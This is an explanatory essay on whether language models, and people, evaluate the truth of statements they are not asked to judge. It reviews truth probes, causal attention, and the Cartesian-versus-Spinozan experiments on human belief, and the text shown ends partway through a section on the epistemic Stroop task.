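# When language models evaluate truth without being asked

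## What would it mean for a model to evaluate truth without being asked?

A language model is a computer program that estimates what comes next in a stretch of text. Chatbots run on language models, as do software agents that read files, search the web and write code. These models read many statements that nobody has asked them to judge, such as a sentence in a report they have to summarise, a premise that a user mentions in passing, or a line of another model's reasoning. When one of these statements is false, the model might work that out as a by-product of reading, or it might process the statement without evaluating whether it is true.

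Default evaluation means working out whether a statement is true when neither the prompt (the text the model receives) nor the task calls for it, while evaluation on request means doing so because the prompt asks for a verdict. The two are hard to tell apart from a model's answers alone. A model asked whether Paris is in Australia will probably say no, but that doesn't show whether it would have evaluated the claim without being asked. Researchers therefore look inside the model, where the way it processes text allows a test that they could not run on a person.

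### Tokens, layers and causal attention

The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a list of numbers, then recomputes that list in a series of steps called layers. These numbers are the model's activations. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and keeps 4,096 numbers for each token at each layer. After the last layer, the model uses the numbers at the final token to assign a probability to every possible next token.

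Language models pass information between tokens through attention. At each layer, every position in the text computes scores for the positions it can draw on, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and takes in a weighted average of the information at those positions. In most current language models, attention is causal, meaning that a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) illustrates this with the phrase "Mike Trout plays for the". When the model updates the numbers for "plays", it can use those for "Mike", "Trout" and "plays", but not those for "for" or "the".

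The restriction is exact. Before the model converts scores into weights, it adds minus infinity to the score of every later position. Each weight is proportional to the exponential of its score, so the weights for later positions are zero. Training cannot loosen this restriction because, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, the mask is built into the network's structure rather than learned.

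### Probes and truth directions

People can't tell what 4,096 numbers encode by looking at them, so researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property of the text from the activations alone. To train a truth probe, they run hundreds or thousands of statements labelled true or false through the model, record the activations at one layer (usually for the last token), and fit the classifier to the labels.

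Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use a linear probe, the common kind. They subtract the mean activation from each statement's activation to get a vector *h*, then fit a vector *w* so that σ(*w*·*h*) is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones, where σ is a function that maps any number to between 0 and 1. The vector *w* is the truth direction. Moving along it leads from activations typical of false statements towards those typical of true ones. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, also get a direction more simply, by subtracting the mean activation of the false statements from that of the true ones.

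Probes are usually scored by AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect ranking gives 1, and a perfectly reversed ranking gives 0. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" and applied it to negated ones like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC fell to about 0. The probe had learned something that correlates with truth in plain sentences and with falsehood in negated ones.

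### One statement, three prompts

Take the false statement "The city of Paris is in Australia." A researcher can give it to a model in three ways:

- alone: "The city of Paris is in Australia."
- with a request before it: "Is the following correct? The city of Paris is in Australia. Answer:"
- with a question after it: "The city of Paris is in Australia. Is this statement true or false?"

A bare statement is one presented without an instruction or question. Poulis and colleagues compare bare statements with prompts that open with a request, and *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tests prompts with the question before the statement and prompts with it after. In each prompt, the statement positions are those of the statement's own tokens, and later positions are those of any tokens that follow. Only the end of the statement is of interest for a probe. If a sentence mentions "Paris"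 and only becomes false at the later word "Australia", the activations over "Paris" cannot yet reflect the error.

Adding a question after the statement doesn't change the activations at the statement's tokens, apart from rounding error. The question can affect only the activations at later positions. At the input, the numbers for "Australia" depend on that token and its position. In layer 1 they depend on the input numbers for "Australia" and the tokens before it, in layer 2 on the layer 1 numbers for the same tokens, and so on to the top. Programs that run language models store the attention data of past tokens and reuse it for each new token, which works, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, because that data never changes. So if a probe can read the statement's falsity off the activations at "Australia" or the full stop, the model computed that information without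 using the question.

When a request such as "Is the following correct?" comes before the statement, every token of the statement can draw on it. Truth information at those positions may therefore result from the request. Poulis and colleagues found that such a request does alter the truth direction.

The comparison rules out only the influence of a question that comes after the statement. Earlier input, such as a chatbot's standing instructions, a previous question or a set of examples, can still prompt the model to evaluate truth. To find out which activations mattered for a verdict, Marks and Tegmark put statements labeled TRUE and FALSE before the one under test. They dropped those examples when they mapped the activations, so that the models would not be "primed" to consider truth. A model that saw thousands of quizzes during training may also have learned to prepare a verdict whenever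 it reads a flat factual claim. That would still be default evaluation, even though the model learned it from earlier requests.

The test also fails for models without strict causal attention. *Segment-Based Attention Masking for GPTs* (2024) describes a variant in which all the tokens of a prompt can attend to each other, so a question at the end can affect how the model represents the statement before it. A negative result is also weak evidence, because a linear probe at one position would miss truth information that the model stores in a nonlinear form or spreads over many positions. Poulis and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

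### Four claims that need different evidence

People who say that a model "knows" a statement is false may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the next.

The weakest claim is that truth is decodable, meaning that a probe can separate true from false statements using the model's activations. A high AUROC on statements outside the probe's training set is enough to support this claim, but for default evaluation the activations must come from statement positions with no request before them. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, gives the usual interpretation of this result, that the model has learned information relevant to the property. However, a probe can be accurate without reporting the model's own judgement. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and predicting the opposite.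 The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on what the uncle says, but they are not his opinions and he does not act on them.

Saying that a model has evaluated a statement is a stronger claim than saying it has registered how familiar the wording is. "Paris" appears with "France" much more often than with "Australia", so a probe that picked up only this difference would do well on plain sentences about cities. In LLaMA-2-70B, an older Meta model, Marks and Tegmark found that truth and the probability the model gave the text correlated at 0.85 for plain city sentences and at −0.63 for their negations, since "France" is the most likely country to follow "The city of Paris is not in". Evidence of evaluation has to come from sets like the negations, where likely statements are often false. Probes that Marks and Tegmark trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance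 on such sets. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt an earlier truth probe that was about 83% accurate on scientific facts but only about 41% accurate on negated versions. Sums are also useful, and Poulis and colleagues compared equations like 37 + 15 = 52 with others whose answers are off by at most ten, so the error is not obvious at a glance.

Familiarity is only one of the properties that a probe can pick up instead of truth. A direction might represent "true and commonly believed", and uncontroversial statements can't rule that out because the true ones are also commonly believed. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) built test sets in which truth conflicts with another property. In one, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the right answer breaks the formatting rule while a wrong answer follows it. Each of the eight probes they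 took from earlier work failed at least one of their three tests. Even with perfect controls, the distinction between evaluation and association would remain somewhat unclear in easy cases. Evaluating a sentence that places Paris in Australia may involve no more than retrieving the country Paris belongs to and registering a mismatch with "Australia".

A model could also contain this kind of information without using it. To show that later processing uses it, researchers have to change the information and see whether the output changes. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, added the direction that separates correct from incorrect answers to the models' activations. The models' yes-or-no verdicts shifted towards "correct" in all fourteen combinations of model and dataset. Marks and Tegmark made a similar intervention. But both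 experiments asked the models for a verdict, so they establish only that models use the information when asked to judge truth.

A test of whether a model evaluates truth by default should look at some output other than a true-or-false verdict. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) sketches a suitable case. A prompt describes a rainy day and offers an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The experimenter shifts the activation that encodes "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was using the encoded truth of that claim to give advice, although nobody had asked it whether umbrellas work. Herrmann and Levinstein concede that real tests are harder than this toy example, since no one has a good overall account of how a model uses its information to produce text.

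The remaining claim is that the model reports what it has worked out, either by answering when asked or by objecting when not asked. Reports are the easiest thing to observe, but they are a poor guide to whether the other claims hold. Laubrock found that probes could detect the truth of negated statements almost perfectly in every model tested, including several base models (models that developers have not yet trained into assistants) whose own true-or-false answers made little use of that information. A model that answers correctly may have started evaluating the statement only when it was asked. And a model that summarises a false report without comment may have evaluated every line but had no reason to mention it.

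### Evaluating a statement and accepting it

Acceptance means treating a statement as true in later processing, whether or not anything checked it. Suppose a prompt reads "The city of Paris is in Australia. Visitors who want warm weather should go in". A model that continues with "January" has accepted the statement, at least for the moment, and one that continues with "July" has not. But we can't tell from "January" alone whether the model evaluated the statement. It may have recognized the statement as false and accepted it anyway, as a reader does with a novel set in an altered world, or it may have accepted it without checking. Default acceptance and default evaluation are therefore separate hypotheses, and both could hold for the same sentence. The debate about humans is largely about acceptance. On the Cartesian account, people first understand a statement and then accept or reject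 it, while on the Spinozan account, understanding a statement already includes accepting it.

Probes can fail to distinguish accepting a statement in context from checking it against stored knowledge. In the experiments in *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024), premises placed before a related sentence shifted where that sentence fell along the truth direction. Moving a premise's representation along the direction also moved the later sentence. A reading of "true" may therefore mean "true given the text so far", which is closer to acceptance than to a check against stored knowledge. But premises that should have made no difference also had a sizeable effect, so the direction does not track acceptance cleanly either. There is some evidence of a signal separate from the truth direction. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), models played characters from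 past eras, and the direction that separated falsehoods those eras believed from other falsehoods was nearly at right angles to the truth direction. Most pairs of directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles, so this result shows little more than that the two signals differ.

### Statements the model reads and answers it gives

Default evaluation concerns the truth of text in the input. Poulis and colleagues, like Marks and Tegmark, distinguish this from the correctness of the model's own output, which much related research studies. Marks and Tegmark also set aside question-and-answer pairs such as "What country is Paris in? France" and falsehoods a model writes because it was prompted to answer wrongly. The distinction matters because a model's activations after it produces an answer may carry traces of how it chose that answer, such as how close another answer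 came to being chosen, and these traces are absent when somebody else wrote the sentence.

When a probe is applied to a model's own answers, it could be tracking either whether an answer is correct or whether the model judges it correct, since the two usually agree. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) separates the two by looking at cases where they conflict. Sometimes it seems to matter little who wrote the answers. Jang and colleagues fitted a probe on answers the model had written, and on another model's answers it came within 0.009 AUROC of a probe fitted for them. However, those prompts asked for a verdict, so the finding may not hold when the model is only reading.

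### What "belief" does and does not mean

Many of these works discuss a model's beliefs, but they use the word in different senses. Herrmann and Levinstein consider an internal representation belief-like to the degree that it is accurate, stays coherent when someone rephrases or negates the sentence, works the same way across subjects, and guides what the model writes. *Are language models rational?* (2024) distinguishes belief by its standard of correctness, under which a belief that is not true is defective. Von Klinski and colleagues define a "default belief" as the position that the ordinary assistant states consistently when it has no incentive to lie, and they check it by sampling five answers to each question.

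None of these senses implies that the model feels convinced of anything. A successful probe also doesn't by itself establish a belief in Herrmann and Levinstein's sense. For example, a truth direction might separate true from false sentences about cities but fail on sums. It would then be accurate in one domain but not uniform across domains, and its accuracy on cities wouldn't show that the model uses it.

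## Do people believe a statement simply by understanding it?

Philosophers disagreed about whether understanding and believing are separate acts long before psychologists studied the question experimentally. René Descartes assigned understanding to the intellect and believing to the will in the *Meditations* (1641). He argued that the intellect presents an idea, and the will then affirms it, denies it or withholds judgment. In his view, people make errors when they affirm something they have not clearly perceived, and they can avoid this by withholding judgment.

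Baruch Spinoza rejected this division. Proposition 49 of Part 2 of the *Ethics* (1677) holds that the mind contains no affirmation or negation beyond what an idea itself involves, from which he concluded that will and intellect are the same thing. On this view, someone who thinks of a winged horse and nothing else thereby affirms that the horse has wings. Doubt comes from further ideas that exclude the horse's existence, and needs no separate act of will. In *Affirmation, Judgment, and Epistemic Theodicy in Descartes and Spinoza*, Lin finds difficulties in Spinoza's official argument for this, and interpreters still disagree about what Spinoza meant by affirmation.

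The psychologist Daniel Gilbert turned the dispute into two models of how a mind handles information. He set them out in a 1991 article, *How Mental Systems Believe*, and tested them in experiments before and after it. In the Cartesian model, a mind first understands a statement and then assesses it, which leads it to accept or reject the statement. In the Spinozan model, the mind accepts a statement in understanding it, and only rejection takes a further, more effortful step. Gilbert gave computers as examples of Cartesian systems, so he did not think that every system that handles information must be Spinozan.

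### The library that tags only fiction

Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, compare the mind to a library that holds a few million books, very few of them fiction. A Cartesian mind is like a library whose staff put a red tag on every work of fiction and a blue tag on everything else, so the librarian knows that nobody has read an untagged book yet. A Spinozan mind is like a library whose staff tag only the fiction. This saves a great deal of work, but a novel that has just arrived looks exactly like nonfiction.

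Once the staff have read and tagged every book, both libraries give the same answers, so an outsider who asks about famous titles can't tell which system is in use. The difference appears only if someone slips *War of the Worlds* onto the shelf and asks about it before anyone reads it. The Cartesian librarian won't know what sort of book it is, while the Spinozan librarian will call it nonfiction.

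Gilbert and colleagues therefore needed to interrupt people while they were processing statements. If people are Cartesian, interruption should impair their judgments of true and false statements similarly, because the same process produces both acceptance and rejection. If they are Spinozan, it should make them mistake false statements for true ones, but not the reverse.

### Nonsense words, smiling men and glarks

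In the first experiment, 35 students at the University of Texas thought they were learning Hopi vocabulary. A computer showed them 28 sentences such as "A twyrin is a doctor", in which the supposed Hopi word was nonsense. A few seconds after each sentence, the screen showed "true", "false" or nothing. On some trials a tone sounded three-quarters of a second after the word appeared, and the student had to press a button as fast as possible. At the end, the students answered questions like "Is a twyrin a doctor?" with one of four buttons: true, false, no information, or never seen.

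In the second experiment, twenty women watched videos of smiling men and learned whether each man's happiness was "true" or "false". The experimenters said they had put some of the men in a sad mood before asking them to smile. This time the interruption was a tone that the women had to classify as high or low. On half the trials, the signal word came before the face, so the women knew in advance whether the smile was false.

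| Share identified correctly | True, no interruption | True, interrupted | False, no interruption | False, interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopi sentences | 55% | 58% | 55% | 35% |
| Smiling faces | 60% | 65% | 65% | 35% |

In both experiments, interruption made people less accurate only on the false items. In the Hopi study, as expected, interruption raised the share of false sentences that students called true from 21% to 33%, while the share of true sentences they called false fell from 22% to 17%. In the face study, warning the women in advance made no detectable difference. Gilbert and colleagues took this as a sign that people can't adopt a sceptical attitude and record a claim as false from the start.

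These are small experiments, though. Each student in the Hopi study saw only two interrupted false sentences, and the rise in "true" answers from 21% to 33% fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .067). Correct "false" answers fell by twenty percentage points, but only twelve of those points went to "true" answers. The rest went to "no information" and "never seen". In the face study, each woman saw just one interrupted face with an advance warning that it was false, which is very little evidence for the claim that warnings don't help.

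These experiments also can't show whether readers check statements on their own. Participants had no way to work out whether a twyrin was a doctor. The experimenters told them whether each statement was true, then measured whether they kept that verdict. The results bear on acceptance and on how people store a correction.

The third experiment comes closer to that. Thirty students learned 20 facts about an imaginary animal, the glark, and saw each fact three times. They then read true and false sentences about glarks, and were told to judge some and only speed-read others. About ten seconds after speed-reading a sentence, they had to judge it. Earlier speed-reading raised correct judgements of true sentences from 91.6% to 95.9% and lowered correct judgements of false ones from 83.1% to 75.5%. Having read a sentence made students more likely to call it true, even when they had learned otherwise.

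The reading times suggest, as Gilbert and colleagues concluded, that the students were not assessing truth as they speed-read. When they judged sentences, they took about a tenth of a second longer over false ones than true ones (1,946 milliseconds against 1,842), but when they speed-read, the times were nearly the same (1,350 and 1,322). This is evidence against default evaluation, at least for people in a hurry who are reading about facts they learned minutes before.

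The speed-reading result is weaker evidence for automatic belief, because a recently read sentence feels familiar, and people tend to rate familiar claims as true. Gilbert and colleagues reply that earlier exposure didn't make students less accurate when they had used it to judge the sentence. But students who have judged a sentence can remember the answer, while those who speed-read it can rely only on its familiarity.

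Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993), in *You can't not believe everything you read*, tested decisions rather than memory. Participants read false information about a criminal defendant or a college student, some of them under time pressure or while doing a second task, and then recommended a sentence or said how much they liked the student. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Do We Believe Everything We're Told?*, gives the prison terms from one of the crime experiments. Some participants had to search for the digit 5 in numbers that scrolled past while they read. They recommended 5.83 years on average when the statements labelled false excused the crime, and nearly twice as long when those statements made it look worse. Participants without the second task recommended 6.03 and 7.03 years respectively.

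This measures acceptance better than the Hopi test does, because readers used the false statements to decide something else and nobody asked them whether the statements were true. But they chose the prison sentence only after reading the whole report. A busy reader may have understood a statement without believing it, missed or forgotten its label, and later relied on the statement from memory.

### Mandelbaum's case for automatic belief

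In *Thinking is Believing*, the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum (2014) defends a stronger version of the Spinozan model, in which people cannot entertain a proposition without believing it. On this view, accepting a proposition is a reflex that takes no effort and happens regardless of what the person already knows. Rejecting it is a separate, optional process that takes effort and can start only after the person believes it. Mandelbaum aims to show that this is a plausible design for a mind, which he distinguishes from establishing it beyond doubt.

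The answer depends largely on what counts as belief. Mandelbaum means a state that comes in degrees and helps to cause behaviour. To produce belief in this sense, entertaining a proposition must raise a person's confidence in it enough that it could lead to action, given suitable desires. This excludes the trivial case in which thinking of something raises the probability a person gives it from zero to one in ten thousand.

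The obvious objection to this theory is that anyone can consider the thought that dogs are made of paper and be quite sure they don't believe it. Mandelbaum replies that people have much less access to their beliefs than they suppose. For example, someone who wonders whether they like pinto beans will probably remember ordering them last week and infer the answer. People can report only what they endorse, which is a conscious judgement. On this account, a person may briefly believe that dogs are made of paper while endorsing the opposite. According to *Spinozan Doxasticism About Delusions* (Bongiorno, 2021), people can hold the many contradictory beliefs that result because the mind stores beliefs in separate fragments, and two conflicting beliefs can coexist as long as nothing activates both at once.

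Mandelbaum also considers a more modest rival explanation, that people may just follow the rule of thumb "accept what you're told". This would be sensible if most information is accurate. People can usually drop a rule of thumb once they learn that it doesn't apply, so Mandelbaum turns to cases where they seem unable to. In a study by Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, participants tried to tell genuine suicide notes from fakes and received made-up scores. Even after the experimenters admitted that the scores were made up, participants still judged their ability at the task by them. Wegner, Coulton and Wenzlaff told participants before the task that the scores would be made up, and the scores had the same effect.

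The advance warning makes this a good argument against a rule that people can switch off at will. The experiment is weaker evidence that belief accompanies understanding, because a number can influence a later estimate even when a person doesn't believe it, and the participants estimated their ability only after seeing a whole series of scores. Mandelbaum also cites the finding that people agree with more items on a personality questionnaire when they have to listen for piano notes at the same time, but this could reflect either belief or a habit of answering yes when distracted.

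### Invented facts and informative falsehoods

Critics of the Hopi study have pointed to its materials, sentences such as "A twyrin is a doctor" that readers can't check against memory. Gilbert and colleagues chose them deliberately. Students would have judged a claim like "pelicans are mammals" as they read it, and the experimenters would have lost control over when assessment took place. The choice is reasonable, but it means that the study leaves out cases where readers could notice a falsehood unaided. According to Nadarevic and Erdfelder (2019), in *More evidence against the Spinozan model*, Richter and colleagues found the Spinozan pattern for claims readers knew little about, such as "toothpaste contains sulfur", but not for claims they knew a lot about, such as "soft soap is edible".

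A defender of the Spinozan model has two answers. First, the students in the glark study had relevant knowledge, and reading false sentences still misled them, though they had acquired that knowledge only minutes earlier. Second, readers of "soft soap is edible" may have accepted it and then rejected it too quickly to be interrupted. But if rejection can be that quick, the interruption method can no longer show that acceptance came first.

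Another objection is that the effect may depend on how informative it is to learn that a statement is false. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005), whose experiment Mandelbaum describes in detail, paired statements with faces and then told participants whether each statement was true of that person. You learn a good deal about someone from the fact that they don't own a television, but almost nothing from the fact that they don't drink tea for breakfast. When the false version was uninformative, interruption made people remember false statements as true, as in the Hopi study. When it was informative, the asymmetry disappeared. According to Nadarevic and Erdfelder, Hasson and colleagues explain this by proposing that people convert an informative denial into a positive fact, such as "not liberal" into "conservative", which they can remember without a "false" tag.

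Mandelbaum objects that the explanation is incoherent. To find out whether a statement's denial would be informative, a person must first consider the statement, and at that point must already either believe it or not. If people could withhold belief then, it would be strange for them to later mark as true exactly those statements they have learned are false and whose falsity is uninformative. Mandelbaum suggests that the result is about memory. A person without a television is surprising, so participants would have thought about that case for longer and remembered it better.

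The memory explanation is plausible, but it undermines Gilbert's results too. If people recall "false" better when they have spent longer thinking about it, the students in his Hopi experiment may have called false sentences true because the tone left them no time to memorise a dull fact. They may never have believed that a twyrin was a doctor. People could also call uninformative statements true without ever having marked them as true, simply because they forgot the verdict and answered "true" when asked.

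### Does answering "true" later show belief at the time?

Gilbert and colleagues had anticipated the worry about guessing. Their test included sentences that the students had never seen, and the students called 8% of these false and only 3% true, so they leaned towards "false" when they had no memory of a sentence. Uncertainty should also slow people down, but the students took no longer to call an interrupted false sentence true (3,405 milliseconds) than to make the same mistake about an uninterrupted one (3,985 milliseconds).

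Neither check settles the matter. The question is how people answer when they remember a sentence but have forgotten its verdict, and people who have never seen the sentence are in a different position. People can also guess quickly if they habitually give the same answer when unsure. And none of the four buttons let students report that they remembered seeing a verdict but not which one. "No information" meant that no verdict had followed the sentence, so these students had to choose between "true" and "false" or give an answer they knew to be wrong.

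The Psychonomic Society's *How do we decide what's true or false?* and other commentaries treat the question as one about memory, but two sets of experiments tested the role of doubt directly. In *Descartes versus Spinoza*, Street and Richardson (2015) found the usual bias towards "true" when people had to choose between true and false. When people could also say they were undecided, the results seemed to fit Descartes's view that people understand a statement before they accept or reject it. In *Aligning Spinoza with Descartes*, Street and Kingstone (2016) report that a second task during learning increased "true" answers only if "unsure" was unavailable. They conclude that distracted people are undecided and guess "true" when they have to choose.

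On Mandelbaum's account, people who consciously judge that they are "unsure" about a statement might still believe it unconsciously. But a "true" answer in the Hopi test was also a conscious judgement, which students had up to nine seconds to make. If "unsure" answers don't show what people believe, "true" answers don't either, and the memory experiments lose most of their value as evidence for the Spinozan model.

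Nadarevic and Erdfelder separate memory from guessing with a model of the steps that lead to an answer. A person recognises a statement with probability *D*. If they do, they remember its verdict with probability *d*, and otherwise guess "true" with probability *a*. If they don't recognise the statement, they may still guess that it is old, with probability *b*, and then guess "true" with probability *g*. The chance of a correct answer about a true statement is therefore

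*Dd* + *D*(1 − *d*)*a* + (1 − *D*)*bg*.

Gilbert and colleagues compared the overall rates of correct answers. Only *d* measures memory for the verdict.

If people tend to guess "true" when they forget whether a statement was true or false, a distraction can seem to harm memory mainly for false statements even when it harms memory for both kinds equally. Suppose people recognise every statement and guess "true" 80% of the time when they have forgotten the verdict. A distraction cuts their memory for verdicts from 50% to 25% for both true and false statements. Correct answers about true statements fall only from 90% to 85%, because most guesses are right, while correct answers about false statements fall from 60% to 40%.

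A constant habit of guessing "true" doesn't reproduce the Hopi figures, because it should also show up without interruption, and there the students were equally accurate on true and false sentences. Guessing could explain the data only if interruption strengthened the habit, or if uninterrupted students remembered "false" better than "true". Chance may also have played a part, since each student had so few interrupted sentences.

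Nadarevic and Erdfelder then ran new experiments and applied their model to the results. In the first, 65 students in Mannheim studied trivia such as "Manama is the capital of Bahrain", each followed by "true", "false" or "uncertain". Students in one group also had to press a key whenever a picture of their supposed mother or little brother appeared. This distraction reduced memory for the labels "true" and "false" alike, as the Cartesian model predicts. The second experiment used nonsense translations like those in the Hopi study, and the distraction reduced memory only for "true". This is the reverse of the Spinozan prediction, and it doesn't fit the Cartesian model well either.

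Nadarevic and Erdfelder suggest that people use both kinds of tag and decide which to store based on context. People learning a language benefit from a correct translation but learn very little from a wrong one, while in a quiz it helps to know both right and wrong answers. This would also explain the television and tea examples.

Nadarevic and Bell (2024), in *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims*, ran a larger test and fixed their analysis in advance. They showed 208 people 60 claims about fictitious products, such as a jam made without additives. A green badge marked a claim as true, a red badge marked it as false, and unchecked claims had no badge. Most claims were true for half the participants, and most were false for the other half. If people tag only falsehoods, a claim with a green badge should leave the same trace in memory as a claim with no badge, so people should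 remember "true" less well than "false". Memory for the two verdicts did not differ in either group. The study had a 95% chance of detecting a difference of 0.15 in *d*, so it could have missed a smaller one.

Gilbert's claim that people store only "false" tags now looks wrong. It is harder to say whether they briefly accept statements while understanding them. Nadarevic and Bell didn't interrupt their participants, who had plenty of time to add a "true" tag to something they already believed. A Spinozan could accept that people use both kinds of tag and still hold that they believe each statement at first. However, the one-sided errors were the main reason to think so, and they have not held up well once researchers allow for doubt and guessing. The evidence still supports a more limited finding, that people who are busy or have forgotten a correction often use false information, especially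 when they know little about the subject and learn little from being told the information is false.

### Predictions for any system that reads

Gilbert's two models describe the order of steps in a process, so they apply to a language model as well as to a person. To test them, an experimenter needs statements that the person or language model cannot check, such as invented facts, and a way to mark some of them as true or false.

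| Test | Cartesian prediction | Spinozan prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Present a new statement with no verdict | The system represents it differently from statements marked true and statements marked false | The system represents it as it does statements marked true |
| Cut processing short after a verdict | The system loses "true" and "false" verdicts alike | The system treats false statements as true and handles true ones correctly |
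| Warn in advance that a statement is false | The system can record it as false from the start | The system still treats it as true first |
| Set a task that depends on the statement, without asking whether it is true | An unchecked statement does not guide the result | An unchecked statement guides the result as if it were true |

A forced choice between "true" and "false" is not enough for any of these tests. The system needs a way to express doubt, and the experimenter needs to know how it responds to new statements. Otherwise a habit of answering "true" will look like acceptance. The task in the last row avoids this problem because it doesn't ask for a verdict on whether a statement is true, just as the experiment with prison terms didn't.

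Statements that the system *can* check allow a further test. In a language model, an experimenter can follow the representation of a sentence such as "The city of Paris is in Australia" from layer to layer. The Spinozan model predicts that the system first represents the sentence in the same way as true ones and may later mark it as false. The Cartesian model predicts that the early representation is neutral, which the experimenter could test by comparing it with those of statements the system has no means of judging. In both models the check is an extra step that may never happen, so a system could fit either one without evaluating anything by default. If the system instead represented the sentence as false as soon as it had combined "Paris" with "Australia", with no neutral or accepting stage first, checking would be part of understanding, and neither model would be right.

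## Do readers check truth when their task does not require it?

Many psychologists who study reading argue that people check text against what they know as part of understanding it, a possibility that Gilbert's two models leave out. They call this checking validation, or epistemic monitoring. On this view, someone who knows what soap is judges "Soft soap is edible" while understanding it, because the knowledge they use to understand the sentence also conflicts with it. Validation would then be a form of default evaluation, since people would do it even when their task had nothing to do with truth.

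### Why understanding might involve checking

The argument for validation starts from a widely held theory that readers build a situation model, a mental representation of the state of affairs that a text describes. Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2008), in *You don't have to believe everything you read*, give the example "Mountains are high". A reader could store this as a bare formula, HIGH(MOUNTAINS), or could picture a row of peaks on the horizon. The picture contains details that the sentence doesn't supply, so the reader has to draw on memory for them. Richter and colleagues argue that people can't build an adequate picture without working out whether what they read is plausible. Singer (2013), in *Validation in Reading Comprehension*, holds that information must pass this check before readers update their situation model.

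Readers also need knowledge to connect one sentence with the next. In an earlier experiment by Singer, people read that Dorothy poured a bucket of water on a bonfire and that the fire grew hotter. They were then quicker to answer "Does water extinguish fire?" than people who had read a version in which one event merely followed the other. In trying to explain why the fire grew hotter, they had apparently recalled that water extinguishes fire, which the story contradicts.

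Readers need knowledge to build a picture, but it doesn't follow that they compare the picture with the world. Anyone can imagine a person eating soap, and readers of fantasy imagine impossible things. Checking would take little effort if the relevant knowledge is already active, but only experiments can show that it happens.

O'Brien and Cook's RI-Val model (resonance, integration and validation) describes how readers could check truth routinely without much effort. *Source credibility modulates the validation of implausible information* (Wertgen and Richter, 2020) explains the three processes. The words on the page automatically activate related memories, the reader links those memories with the text, and a matching process compares the result with whatever knowledge is active. The processes overlap, and readers move on once the match is good enough, so a false sentence may slow them down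 only when they reach the next one. Readers don't deliberately search memory during this process, so a fact that the words don't bring to mind can't help them check the sentence.

### Gilbert's experiment with real facts

Richter and colleagues first repeated Gilbert's Hopi experiment with statements about the real world. Thirty-six psychology students studied 96 sentences and their verdicts, with a distracting tone on half the trials. A dozen other students had judged some of the sentences confidently and almost unanimously, such as "Perfume contains scents" and "Soft soap is edible". They had split evenly on others, such as "Krypton is a noble gas" and "Toothpaste contains sulfur". The 36 participants later answered questions about the sentences against a deadline of between 1.4 and 2.4 seconds.

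The distraction lowered accuracy on unfamiliar false statements from 55% to 45% but made no detectable difference on true statements. Gilbert had found the same pattern. On familiar false statements, accuracy fell only from 83% to 79%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Knowledge clearly protected the students, though the experiment doesn't show that it protected them completely.

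Students could have rejected "Soft soap is edible" at the test even if they had not checked it when they first read it. But when Richter and colleagues shortened the deadlines for answering, students lost less accuracy on statements about familiar subjects if they had already studied those statements, which suggests that they had done some of the checking during study. However, they had also seen the verdicts during study and knew they had to remember them.

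The second experiment left out the verdicts. Thirty-eight students studied only familiar statements. Half had to remember whether each statement was true, and the other half had to remember only the statements. The two groups did about equally well on a later truth test. Accuracy was 82% for studied statements, with or without the distracting tone, and 73% for statements the students had not studied. The gain was largest for false statements, which students rejected 65% of the time when they were new and 78% of the time when they had studied them without interruption. Reading a false statement made students better at rejecting it later, whereas speed-reading one in Gilbert's glark study had made them worse. Part of the gain may come from faster responses, since late answers counted as errors.

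The similarity of the two groups is weak evidence that the goal made no difference. The experiment had only a 58% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of the goal. Students with the memory task may also have chosen to evaluate the statements, as Richter and colleagues acknowledge, perhaps because noticing that a sentence is absurd makes it easier to remember.

### One trial of the epistemic Stroop task

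In the classic Stroop task, people name the colour in which words are printed. They slow down when the word "red" is printed in blue because they can't help reading it. Richter and colleagues adapted this into the epistemic Stroop task, in which people judge spelling and the truth or falsity of the sentence interferes with their judgments.

Suppose the sentence is "Soft soap is edible", which is three words in German, the language of the experiment. The words appear on a screen one at a time, for 750 milliseconds each. A tone sounds 400 milliseconds after the last word appears, and the student must press one key if that word is spelled correctly and another if it isn't. "Edible" is spelled correctly, so the right answer is "yes", whether or not the sentence is true. If the student has still registered the sentence as false, they will tend to answer "no" and must overcome that tendency. After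 "Mountains are high", the tendency is towards "yes", which helps. On some other trials the last word is misspelled, so "no" is correct. On others the tone comes at an earlier word, so the student has to attend to all three.

Thirty-two students took part in this experiment. Another experiment, with 37 students, showed the words faster, for 300 or 600 milliseconds each, and included more sentences about unfamiliar facts to discourage deliberate strategies.

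| Mean time to answer | After a true sentence | After a false sentence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes", slower presentation | 744 ms | 893 ms | 149 ms |
| "No", slower presentation | 682 ms | 729 ms | 46 ms |
| "Yes", faster presentation | 697 ms | 912 ms | 215 ms |
| "No", faster presentation | 758 ms | 790 ms | 32 ms |

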